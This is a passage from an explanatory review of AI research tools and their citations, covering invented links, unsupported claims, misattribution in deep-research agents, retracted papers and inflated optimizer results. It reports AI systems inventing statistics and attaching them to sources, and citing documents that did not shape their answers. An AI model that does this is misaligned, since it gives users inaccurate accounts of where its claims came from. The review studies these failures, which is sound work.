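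OpenScholar cites passages that its search returned, so it has little room to invent sources. General chat programs and deep research agents write out web addresses, and they can get them wrong even with a search tool. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) collected the addresses that ten products from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic cited in answers to research questions. When an address failed to load, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted the address as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it didn't.

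Depending on the product, 3.0% to 13.3% of the addresses were invented by this definition. The two deep research agents had very different rates. Google's had a rate of 13.3%, compared with 4.8% for the same model with ordinary search. OpenAI's had a rate of 3.5%, lower than any of the four OpenAI models with ordinary search. Together, the two agents had a rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. Google's agent also cited about 113 addresses per question, so a typical report from it contained about 15 invented ones, compared with one or two in a report from OpenAI's.

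Rao and colleagues describe their estimates as conservative, but their method can also overestimate, because the archive does not hold every page that has existed. Failure rates also vary by subject. In a second set of questions, 4.0% of the addresses Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in mathematics failed to load, compared with 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. Those figures include stale pages.

Software can catch most of these errors. Rao and colleagues released urlhealth, a short program that requests each address and looks for an archived copy if the page is missing. They had three models answer 435 questions, using the program to check their links and replacing those that failed. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, also used the program but kept giving addresses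 the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of its links were still dead.

The figures below 1% are somewhat too low. The program could not classify 10 to 20% of the addresses, often because a site blocked automated visits. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of those in a real browser, about 11% were neither live nor blocked. A separate breakdown of GPT-5.1's final answers also lists 1.8% of its addresses as probably invented, which is hard to reconcile with 0.6%. A few percent is a safer estimate of what remained for that model.

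All the models in this audit date from 2025 or earlier. In a May 2026 test by researchers at the consultancy PwC, only one of 2,159 links from GPT-5.4 failed. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 94% of links worked for each of the eleven commercial models tested. The failures included paywalls and blocked visits as well as missing pages.

Some systems for scientific writing prevent invented references by not letting the language model write the bibliography. In *PaperClaw* (2026), ordinary code builds the bibliography from scholarly indexes, and the model can cite only what is in it. *BizSage* (2026), which describes an assistant for business research, reports that a check against Crossref, a registry of publications, found no invented references among the 894 in twenty of the assistant's literature surveys. The developers ran that check themselves.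 They also checked whether the cited papers belonged to the right field, which an existence check does not test. About 40% of the valid citations from a rival system, InternAgent-1.5, came from unrelated fields.

### Invented references in the papers themselves

Invented references have also spread into the literature that these systems search. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv (a preprint server for biology), SSRN (mainly social science) and PubMed Central (published biomedical papers). They looked up each title in two large indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and then in Google Scholar.

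A cited title that can't be found may be invented, but it may also contain a typing error or refer to an obscure report that no index covers. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how often titles were missing before language models came into wide use, and attributed only the later increase to AI. By August 2025, the increase was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. The average arXiv paper in the audit has about 30 references, so 0.39% is roughly one invented reference for every eight or nine papers.

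These rates are far below the 3 to 13% for AI tools, as expected, because authors also find papers themselves and remove some of the bad suggestions. The audit does not measure any AI tool directly, but it suggests that many authors accept suggestions without checking them. Many otherwise ordinary papers contain a few invented references each, and papers with more signs of AI writing contain more of them.

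Later checks removed few of the errors. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. Among bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in PubMed Central, 85.3% of the untraceable references remained after publication. Some of these references now have Google Scholar entries because other papers cite them, so finding an entry with no link to the paper doesn't confirm that the paper exists.

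Fabricated references continued to increase in 2026. A *Lancet* study of biomedical papers, cited in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that confirmed cases at one computing education conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. It also describes a reference with a real title and venue but entirely wrong authors, which a check of titles alone would miss.

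### Real sources that do not support the sentence

A working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. Onweller and colleagues tested this by having 14 models write cited reports on 130 research questions. Their software paired each claim with its link and fetched the page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the claim's specific facts, numbers and dates.

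| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |

The scoring in the last column may be too harsh. The judge failed any claim it was unsure about. When a paragraph ended with a single link, the software also checked every earlier uncited sentence against that page, though the link may have been meant only for the last sentence. These choices affect all the models, so the gaps between the columns are probably real even if the exact percentages are inaccurate.

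Citations supported agents' claims less often when the agents searched more. Onweller and colleagues limited how many times GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could use their tools. When the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Opus 4.6, although nearly all links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. Longer searches probably also lead to longer reports with more detailed claims, which are harder to support. The extra searching that helped agents find more useful papers in INSPIRE may therefore make individual citations less reliable.

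Michaels and Johnson (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, tested newer models on 47 scientific questions. Each question came with ten documents, some of them irrelevant. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were very good at picking the right ones: 90% of the documents that GPT-5.5 cited were relevant, as were all of those that Opus 4.7 cited. But the cited documents supported only 42% of the claims in GPT-5.5's answers and 53% in Opus 4.7's. (Michaels and Johnson call this citation faithfulness, but it measures support and not whether the documents shaped the answer.)

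For GPT-5.5, the figure rose to 56% when the judge considered all ten documents, so some claims had support in a document the model hadn't cited. The rest had no support in any of the ten. The result is tentative because all the scores come from one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and nobody had checked its scoring against human judgments for this task. The instructions also asked the models to synthesize the documents, which encourages conclusions that no document states outright.

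AI answers to medical questions can also include valid links to sources that don't fully support their claims. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, discusses this problem using SourceCheckup, a test of whether cited sources support the medical statements in AI answers. The problem occurred even when the model used retrieval. The paper adds that a source may support a claim but be inadequate for the reader's purpose, for instance because it studied a different population.

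Other published citation scores measure different things. *DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the AI search company Perplexity, reports citation scores from 42% to 65%, with Perplexity's own system in first place. The benchmark awards those points mainly for citing primary documents, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of claims were supported. Scores also depend on which model grades the answers. The leading system's overall score was 70.5% when Gemini 3 Pro graded it and 50.4% when GPT-5.2 did, although every grader ranked it first.

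A low citation score can also mean that a system rarely cites anything. *DREAM* (2026) gives an open-source research agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 a citation integrity score of 4.78, mainly because the agent seldom cited sources for its claims. The same agent scored highest of the three tested on factual accuracy and on covering the key information, but its reports gave readers few citations to check.

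### Which part of the system makes the errors

A sentence in a long report may have passed through several language models, and any of them can introduce an error. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three open-source deep research systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In May 2026 these were the top three open-source systems on a widely used leaderboard. All three divide the work in a similar way. Searchers collect and condense web pages, researchers write notes with citations, and an orchestrator directs the other agents and assembles the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter that writes the chapters.

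Hirsch and colleagues compared what each agent wrote with the material that the agent had received. For each sentence, a language model worked through these steps:

1. Copy out every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If the passages don't fully support it, the agent made something up.
2. Set aside the passages that have no citation. If the others are no longer enough, the agent relied on uncited material.
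3. Look for citations on the sentence itself. If it has none, the agent dropped them.
4. Keep only the passages whose sources the sentence cites. If these are not enough, the agent left out a source that it needed.

To trace an error, the researchers started with an unsupported sentence in the final report and checked whether the orchestrator had handled it correctly. If it had, they moved back to the agent that supplied the material, and continued until they found an error or reached the original web page. On 50 sentences, the automatic labels matched those of human annotators 76% of the time.

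The results cover 20 research tasks:

| System | Citation recall of final report | Errors starting at the orchestrator | Errors that were made-up content |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

Most of AI-Q's errors were lost or incomplete citations. The agent had read something that supported the sentence, but a reader couldn't find it from the citation. If the first and last columns are combined, roughly one in eight sentences that needed a citation contained made-up content. MS-Agent's recall was low partly because its reports sometimes cited the reporter's internal notes instead of the original sources. More seriously, TrajectoryKit's orchestrator repeatedly invented precise statistics and attached them to sources that did not contain them. TrajectoryKit runs on a much smaller model than the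 other two systems' orchestrators, which may explain the difference, but Hirsch and colleagues did not test this by swapping models.

The orchestrator is assigned a large share of the errors partly because the tracing runs backwards and stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher and the orchestrator both introduced errors into a sentence, only the orchestrator's is counted. When they were tested separately, AI-Q's orchestrator made mistakes in 30.9% of its sentences and its researchers in 70.8% of theirs. The most reliable material in AI-Q was text copied word for word from a single page, which had problems in 3.8% of cases, compared with 62.0% for summaries that combined several pages.

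Based on these findings, Hirsch and colleagues tested two fixes to AI-Q separately on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator the word-for-word extracts instead of the researchers' notes. The other added an instruction not to use information without a citation. Each raised citation recall from 64.5% to about 70% and left the quality of the reports unchanged. Precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and to 91.0% with the instruction. The gains in recall are only slightly larger than the standard error of each score, about four points, so a larger test might find a smaller effect. With either fix, about 30% of the sentences that needed support still lacked it.

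### Citations added after the answer

A citation can pass every test so far and still misrepresent where the answer came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the model had the document available and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it. An answer the model gives from memory with a matching citation looks the same as one drawn from the document, so the researchers had to intervene to tell the two apart.

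Wallat and colleagues used Command R+, an open model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. For each factual question, the model received five Wikipedia passages and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had backed with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document, and asked the question again. The phrase alone provides no evidence, so if the model now cites the altered document, it is probably matching words to an answer it already has.

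When the phrase was in a randomly chosen document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases. The figure rose to 55% when the model had already cited the document for something else, and to 57% when the document was relevant but the model had not cited it before.

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations, but 57% is the share of planted documents that the model cited in the condition where it cited the most. It does not estimate how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. Another possible explanation for the two high figures is that the model read the planted documents and misjudged them, since a passage about large penguins that ends with "Emperor penguin" looks a little like evidence. The study tested a compressed version of one 2024 model on simple questions, and Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that showing how common the behaviour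 is would take more models and data. They also describe a more direct test that they did not run, which is to change the relevant fact in the cited document and see whether the answer, or the evidence the model uses for it, changes too.

Some systems are designed to add citations after writing the answer, as OpenScholar does for sentences that still lack one. In the ALCE experiments, Gao and colleagues did this for whole answers. They had ChatGPT answer from memory, then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. These answers contained 38.3% of the expected facts, close to the 40.4% in answers that ChatGPT wrote from retrieved passages. But their citation recall was only 26.7%, compared with 73.6% for the answers written from passages, meaning that the attached passages usually didn't support the sentences.

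Michaels and Johnson suspect that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also answered largely from memory, which would explain why the models chose the right documents but made claims not found in them. The models' scores are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it, because a model can also misread a document it did use.

An unfaithful citation keeps the user from seeing how little the search contributed to the advice. If the model had already chosen a smaller batch size before reading any papers, a paper showing that smaller batches do harm might not have changed its recommendation.

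### What has improved

AI systems have improved most clearly at citing papers that exist. In experiments from 2023 to 2025 that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, language models invented 19.9% to 91.4% of the references they generated. The commercial models that Onweller and colleagues tested in 2026 produced working links at least 94% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first comes from tests of memory and the second from tests of links, and much of the improvement probably comes from giving models a search tool. Existence is also the easiest property to enforce, because a program can look up a title or web address without understanding the claim.

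There is no similar record of whether cited papers support the claims beside them, because the tests from 2023 and 2026 used different questions, sources and judges. The best available comparison, between successive models in Onweller and colleagues' test, shows no steady improvement. Support rose from 51.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 58.7% for Sonnet 4.6, but it fell from 76.8% to 54.2% between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and from 58.8% to 47.7% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Stronger models released since then may do better. *The Agentic Scientist*, published in October 2026, describes an AI-written paper that still needed this kind of correction. Before submitting it to a conference, researchers checked every reference by hand, removed several that did not support the claims beside them, and added important ones that the system had left out.

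## How does outdated or withdrawn work get into the advice?

Advice can be out of date even when the cited paper exists and fully supports it. This happens in four ways. The system's index, its stored copy of the literature, may be old. The index may be current, but the search may rank an old paper above the one that replaced it. The language model may rely on what it learned in training even when given newer evidence. Or the system may have no information about a correction, a better paper or a retraction (a journal's formal notice that a paper is no longer part of the reliable record).

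In each case, the user sees an old claim with a real citation, but the remedies differ. For example, updating the index doesn't help if the model doesn't use the results it returns.

### Old indexes and old papers ranked first

An index becomes outdated when it stops receiving new papers or when the copies it holds no longer match the current versions. OpenScholar's store ends in October 2024, so by December 2026 it lacked more than two years of papers, which the system could reach only through its keyword and web searches. Users can sometimes spot this gap from the dates of the cited papers. Outdated copies are harder to notice because a system can add thousands of papers a week without ever checking whether the older ones have been revised or withdrawn.

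Even with a perfect index, the search can rank a paper on an outdated method above one on its replacement. The two papers usually cover the same topic, so their embeddings are similar, and a preference for highly cited papers, like OpenScholar's, then favours the older one.

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) measured how often old and new information appear together in web search results. They collected facts that had recently changed, such as an athlete's club, and checked the snippets, the short extracts shown in a list of results. For athletes, the snippets included the current club in 72% of cases and the former club in 70%. For financial facts, they included the current value in 90% of cases and the old one in 44%. A model that reads such a list often sees both answers and must work out which is newer.

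### Answering from snippets

Walters and colleagues mainly studied what models do with these lists. They used 225 facts that had changed after February 16, 2026, the latest training cutoff reported for any of the models, so the models should not have learned the new values in training. The facts covered six areas: 62 changes to drug labels, 52 financial facts such as quarterly revenue, 47 athletes' transfers, 43 deaths, 13 changes reported in company filings, mostly of senior executives, and eight chemicals with a new cancer classification.

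The researchers first tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, with its own web search. For each fact, they then gave Luna and six configurations of open-weight models, which anyone can download, the same list of ten results. Each list included a page with the right answer, and the models could open pages from the list. Some prompts asked for the fact directly, and others asked whether a statement containing the old or the new value was accurate.

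Search raised every model's accuracy on the statements, by 27 to 42 percentage points, and the models answered 86% to 95% of the direct questions correctly. But they often answered without opening any of the search results. In one case, Luna had to check whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. It ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and confirmed the claim, citing an old article on PayPal's site, although Chriss's successor had taken over five months earlier.

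Answers based only on snippets were outdated more often, as the combined results from the controlled searches show:

| What the model did | Outdated answers | Answers contradicted by a cited page |
|---|---|---|
| Opened no page | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Opened a page but did not cite it | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Opened a page and cited it | 1.3% | 2.3% |

(Walters and colleagues call the citations in the last column unfaithful, but the measure concerns support: the cited page contradicts the answer.)

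Snippet-only answers were outdated 6.4% of the time, against 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. This gap partly reflects differences between models, so it doesn't measure how much opening a page would help. Reliance on snippets ranged from 2.6% of searches for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for qwen3-8b, which was also the least accurate model on direct questions. Sports also accounts for much of the gap. Among the open-weight models, 53 of 262 snippet-only answers about athletes (20.2%) were outdated. Excluding answers about athletes from both groups narrows the gap to about 3.1% against 1.2%.

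Luna's results also suggest that snippets are sometimes enough. With its normal search tool, Luna opened no page in 53.6% of searches, compared with 9.9% in the controlled test, yet it answered direct questions slightly more accurately (93.5% against 91.8%).

On direct questions that asked for sources, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers led to pages that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of the 694 attached to current answers. A reader who opened the link would therefore catch most of these errors. Asking a second model is less reliable, because the models tended to fail on the same questions. In the controlled test, 13% of answers were outdated on questions where Luna had given an outdated answer with its own search, compared with 5% on the other questions.

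Another test resembles asking a system to add references to a draft. The models received a list of statements about a person or a drug, one of them outdated, and had to supply sources. Luna failed to flag the outdated statement in 10 of 81 lists, and gpt-oss-120b in 29 of 44.

Applying these results to research advice is an inference, because the facts mostly concern sports, finance and medicine. A player's transfer makes the old answer false on a particular day, but an older optimizer still works after a better one appears. The drug labels are probably the closest comparison. Their snippets contained the new information for only 5 of 62 facts, because it was deep in a long document. A method's settings and limitations are often deep in a paper too, so a model that reads only snippets or abstracts is likely to miss changes to them. Stronger models than Luna may open more pages, but the study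 did not test any.

### When the model has the right page

Walters and colleagues also tested whether the errors disappear when the model is given the page. They took 50 athletes who had changed clubs and asked three models whether each athlete still played for the old one. Each model answered under three conditions: with no evidence, with a list of ten search results, and with the athlete's current Wikipedia page in the prompt. The table shows how often the models accepted the outdated claim. The totals vary because some replies were empty.

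| Model | No evidence | Search results | Page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| qwen3-8b | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma did not open a page in any of its 14 failures with search, and it made no errors when the page was put in its prompt. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of snippet-only answers, because the questions and models stayed the same. However, putting the page in the prompt also removed the other search results, some of which named the old club, so reading the page may not explain all of the improvement.

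Without evidence, qwen3-8b accepted only one outdated claim, but with search it accepted 16. The search results therefore probably introduced many of the errors, which doesn't fit the idea that the model keeps relying on its memory despite new evidence. It still made eight errors when given the right page. An athlete's page usually lists former clubs too, and a small model may confuse them with the current one.

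Repeating the question after each opened page corrected 41 of 157 failures in the test with lists of statements. Some of these corrections may be due to chance, since the researchers reran only the failed cases.

To see why errors remain, Walters and colleagues looked inside the three models. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts its internal state, and picks the next word after the last layer. A technique called the logit lens converts the state at any layer into scores for possible next words. The prompts gave a short list of facts that included the athlete's old club and ended with an unfinished sentence, such as "Anthony Gordon plays for". A second version of each prompt added the current Wikipedia page. The effect of the page on each club's score is

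$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = s(\text{new} \mid \text{page}) - s(\text{new} \mid \text{no page}),$$
$$\Delta_{\text{old}} = s(\text{old} \mid \text{page}) - s(\text{old} \mid \text{no page}),$$

where $s$ is the club's score at a given layer. If the model uses the page well, $\Delta_{\text{new}}$ is positive and $\Delta_{\text{old}}$ is negative. In a late layer of qwen3-8b, Gordon's page raised the score of Barcelona, his new club, by 15.59 and lowered that of Newcastle United, his old one, by 5.96. Barcelona gained 21.55 points on Newcastle, and the model answered correctly.

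Across the 40 cases that qwen3-8b got right, the page raised the new club's score by an average of 9.46 over the upper third of the model's layers and lowered the old club's by 7.39. In its 13 failures, the page raised the new club's score by only 3.42 and lowered the old club's by 2.41, which was not enough. The new club's score was ahead early in the upper layers, but the old club's overtook it in the last few. The same reversal appeared in gpt-oss-20b. In gemma-4-31b, the old club's score rose first and stayed ahead.

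This shows old information overriding new evidence, but the old information could have come from the prompt, which named the old club, rather than from training. A similar case in research advice might be a system that is given a newer paper and a project document naming last year's best method. The measurements also do not establish what causes the reversal. That would require changing the internal states and checking whether the answer changes.

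### Retracted papers in AI answers

Retracted papers are a clearer test of whether a system recognises discredited work, because each one has a public notice. For *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) chose 217 papers that had received a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted most of them, and the rest had corrections or had drawn serious criticism. The researchers gave each title and abstract to GPT-4o mini 30 times and asked it to rate the research quality. None of the 6,510 replies mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. On average, 73% of the papers received a grade between "internationally excellent" and "world leading".

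Thelwall and colleagues then took 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two thirds of the answers were at least partly positive. One claim, from a paper retracted in 2012, concerned the earliest known species of cheetah, which was based on a single fossil that turned out to be a forgery. But two thirds is not an error rate, because a claim in a retracted paper may still be true. For 26 papers in the original sample, the journal had published a replacement.

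In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) later asked three open-weight models directly about 161 of the retracted papers. The models had no search tool, but journals had retracted all of the papers at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of them as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. The detailed reasons the models gave for retractions were usually wrong. Given the full text of papers that had not been retracted, the models wrongly called them retracted in only 55 of about 49,000 usable answers.

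Both studies also accidentally tested how models respond to visible retraction notices. In the first, two of the abstracts turned out to be retraction notices, and GPT-4o mini gave those papers average grades of 1.01 and 1.13 out of 4. In the second, three papers in the comparison group had "RETRACTED" at the start of their titles, and models given the full text recognised this in eight of nine answers. These are very few cases, but they suggest that models respond to a retraction notice when it is in the text they receive. A search system could therefore help by attaching each paper's current status to every passage it sends to the model.

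Tests of literature tools show that many did not do this in 2025. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted papers (the ten most cited and five of the most recent). For each paper, they requested an overview of its topic, a list of relevant papers and a summary of the paper, then asked whether it had been retracted and why.

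| Tool | All five answers correct | Retracted paper in overview or list without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Gemini | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Perplexity | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| SciSpace | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| ScienceOS | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Consensus | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

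The last three tools are the ones designed for research. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools rely on databases that are not regularly updated with retractions, but they did not test this explanation. They also scored strictly, counting a reply as wrong if it called a paper "heavily criticized" without saying that it was retracted.

The last column matters more for advice, since users asking what to do rarely ask whether each source is still valid. A low number there may mean that the tool didn't find the paper rather than that it screened it out. Recognising a retraction when asked is also different from mentioning it unprompted. Claude answered all five questions correctly for seven papers, but included six in its overviews or lists without a warning.

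MIT Technology Review ran a similar test in June 2025, with questions based on 21 retracted papers. According to an extract on beSpacific, Ai2's ScholarQA referenced 17 of them, Perplexity 11 and Elicit five.

Some tools do warn users about retractions. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay describes trying eight tools on a well-publicised retracted paper about mentoring in science. Elicit's paper search, ScholarQA and several deep research agents flagged the retraction. This was a favourable case, because a web search could also find news about the paper. Tay also points out that users upload PDFs of retracted papers themselves. A copy saved before the retraction contains no notice.

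Vendors' most general change has been to give chat models live web search, which lets them find a retraction notice but doesn't guarantee that they look for one. In June 2025, OpenAI's help documentation did not mention retractions. When Thelwall and colleagues asked the company's support chatbot, it replied that ChatGPT would not filter out retracted research or alert users to it without being asked. A chatbot's reply is weak evidence of company policy, but it matches the test results.

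### arXiv versions and withdrawals

Authors can revise a paper on arXiv without going through a journal, so an index may hold an older version than the one a reader sees. Suppose version 1 of a paper reports that a method improves accuracy by 4 points. The authors then find a bug in their code, and version 2 reports an improvement of 1 point. An index that still holds version 1 will keep supplying the 4-point figure. If the system's link has no version number, it will take the reader to version 2, and the reader may conclude that the model invented the 4-point figure when it had correctly reported the outdated copy.

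When authors withdraw a paper from arXiv, the version that announces the withdrawal has no text to download. A program that collects full texts may therefore keep the last version that had text, which is the one the authors withdrew, unless its designers planned for this. The reason for the withdrawal appears in the paper's arXiv listing, so a system that stores only passages from the paper won't include it.

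When a journal retracts a paper, its notice applies to the published article. A preprint on arXiv stays as it was unless someone updates or withdraws it. Systems that can't get past the journal's paywall often use the free preprint, so they are more likely to read the copy without the notice.

An index of papers can fall out of date within a day. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

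OpenAI quickly published a notice in the repository's change log. But any index that copied the manuscripts on the first day and never checked for updates would still hold all three, with nothing in their text to show that the results had failed. A system could then retrieve one, quote it accurately and cite it for a result that its publisher no longer supports. There is no evidence that this has happened with these three, but it could happen wherever a notice is stored separately from the paper.

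A system that removes a withdrawn paper from its index can still recommend a method from a later paper that depends on the withdrawn one. OpenAI knew which of its papers relied on the faulty argument and withdrew them together, including the two dependent manuscripts. When the papers have different authors, nobody may be responsible for finding the later papers that are affected.

### The risk of preferring new papers

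Retractions and withdrawals produce a notice, but no registry records when a better method makes a paper outdated. The evidence that a paper is outdated is in later papers, so a designer might reasonably make the search favour recent work.

This creates the opposite error, because new papers have had less testing. On the day OpenAI posted its manuscripts, a search that put the newest results first would have favoured the three faulty ones over older, established work. Most errors take much longer than a day to find. One of the 15 papers that Labenbacher and colleagues used, on a protein linked to memory loss in Alzheimer's disease, appeared in *Nature* in 2006, and the journal retracted it only in 2024. An older paper can still be wrong, but other researchers have had time to repeat the experiment or find the mistake. Few of the papers that arXiv received in October 2026 can have had that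 scrutiny yet.

How quickly a paper goes out of date also depends on what the system cites it for. A claim that a method is the best available can become false within weeks. Recommended settings may stay correct until the software or hardware changes. A mathematical derivation stays valid as long as its assumptions hold. A large, careful medical trial may remain better evidence than several small ones published since.

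The batch-size advice came from an old source that was still useful. Paper Lantern reports that the square-root rule worked for the coding agent, but a search limited to the past year would have excluded the 2022 paper behind it.

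## What happens when a paper, or its summary, overstates the result?

A cited recommendation can also mislead because it rests on an overstated result, one presented as larger, more general or more certain than the evidence supports. Sometimes the paper itself overstates the result, for instance by comparing its method with a weak competitor. Sometimes a language model leaves out the conditions under which the result held, which adds to any overstatement already in the paper.

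### Weak baselines

The gain a machine learning paper reports depends on the baseline as much as on the new method. Researchers have more reason to tune their own method carefully than to spend weeks tuning the baseline they hope to beat. They may also test only small models, or stop the comparison when the new method happens to be ahead.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, measured how much this matters for optimizers. AdamW, a variant of Adam, has long been the standard choice for training language models. Papers on its rivals have claimed speed-ups of 1.4 times for Soap, 2 times for Muon, Sophia and Mars, and 3 times for Dion. The speed-up is the amount of text AdamW needs to reach a given loss (a measure of prediction error), divided by the amount the new optimizer needs. If the AdamW in the comparison has poor settings, that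 ratio has two parts:

$$\frac{D_{\text{untuned}}}{D_{\text{new}}} = \frac{D_{\text{untuned}}}{D_{\text{tuned}}} \times \frac{D_{\text{tuned}}}{D_{\text{new}}}.$$

Here $D$ is the amount of training text. Only the second factor measures the new optimizer's advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AdamW needs 22 billion words with poor settings and 11 billion with good ones, and that the new optimizer needs 10 billion. The paper would report a speed-up of 2.2, but the new optimizer is only 1.1 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The other factor of 2 comes from improving AdamW's settings, which doesn't require the new optimizer.

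An overstatement by a factor of 2 is realistic. Several papers had taken their AdamW settings from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Wen and colleagues found that changing one of those settings, the learning rate, made training about twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters.

They then tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers in the same way. For each optimizer, they varied one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated the process until no change helped. This took too much compute for their largest models, with 1.2 billion parameters, so they predicted the best settings from those of the smaller models and checked the prediction with one full search for AdamW.

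After equal tuning, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and Soap, were that fast only on the smallest models, with 130 million parameters. Their advantage fell to about 1.3 times on mid-sized models and 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the faster optimizers no longer produced better scores on standard tests. After the longest training runs, models trained with AdamW averaged 67.15% and those trained with Muon averaged 66.98%.

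The 1.1-fold saving is in training text, not time. Each step of an optimizer like Muon takes up to 10% longer than a step of AdamW in a good implementation, which could cancel most of the gain. Wen and colleagues predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but they did not train models that large. At least one much larger model, Kimi K2, was trained with a version of Muon.

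The Soap paper's result came closest to the re-test's, and it is one of the few papers that tuned the baseline separately, which supports the view that poor tuning caused much of the inflation in other papers. But a careful reader can't always find the problem. The Sophia paper did tune AdamW's learning rate, but its code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made the best learning rate for AdamW unusually low. In the re-test, Sophia gave no significant speed-up on models below half a billion parameters.

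The result of a re-test also depends on its conditions. Wen and colleagues discuss another re-test, by Semenov and colleagues, in which Mars and another optimizer, AdEMAMix, beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov's most carefully tuned runs used 20,000 or 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per step, while Wen's used at least 400,000. Small batches are noisier, and Mars and AdEMAMix are good at averaging out noise.

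The coding agent in the batch-size example cut its batch size from 64K to 16K. If those figures count tokens, as they usually do, its runs were much closer to the rival's conditions. A system that recommended Muon to this agent and cited Wen and colleagues would be citing a careful paper that tested batches at least six times as large as the agent's.

The problem is older than language models. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) raised it for programs that suggest films or products to users, where neural networks had become the dominant approach. A longer study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), tested neural methods presented at prestigious conferences between 2015 and 2018. Simple methods, such as suggesting whatever similar users liked, could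 beat 11 of the 12 neural methods that the team reproduced. Anyone who asked for the best recent method in those years would have been given a well-cited one that was probably worse than a much older technique.

### Recent audits

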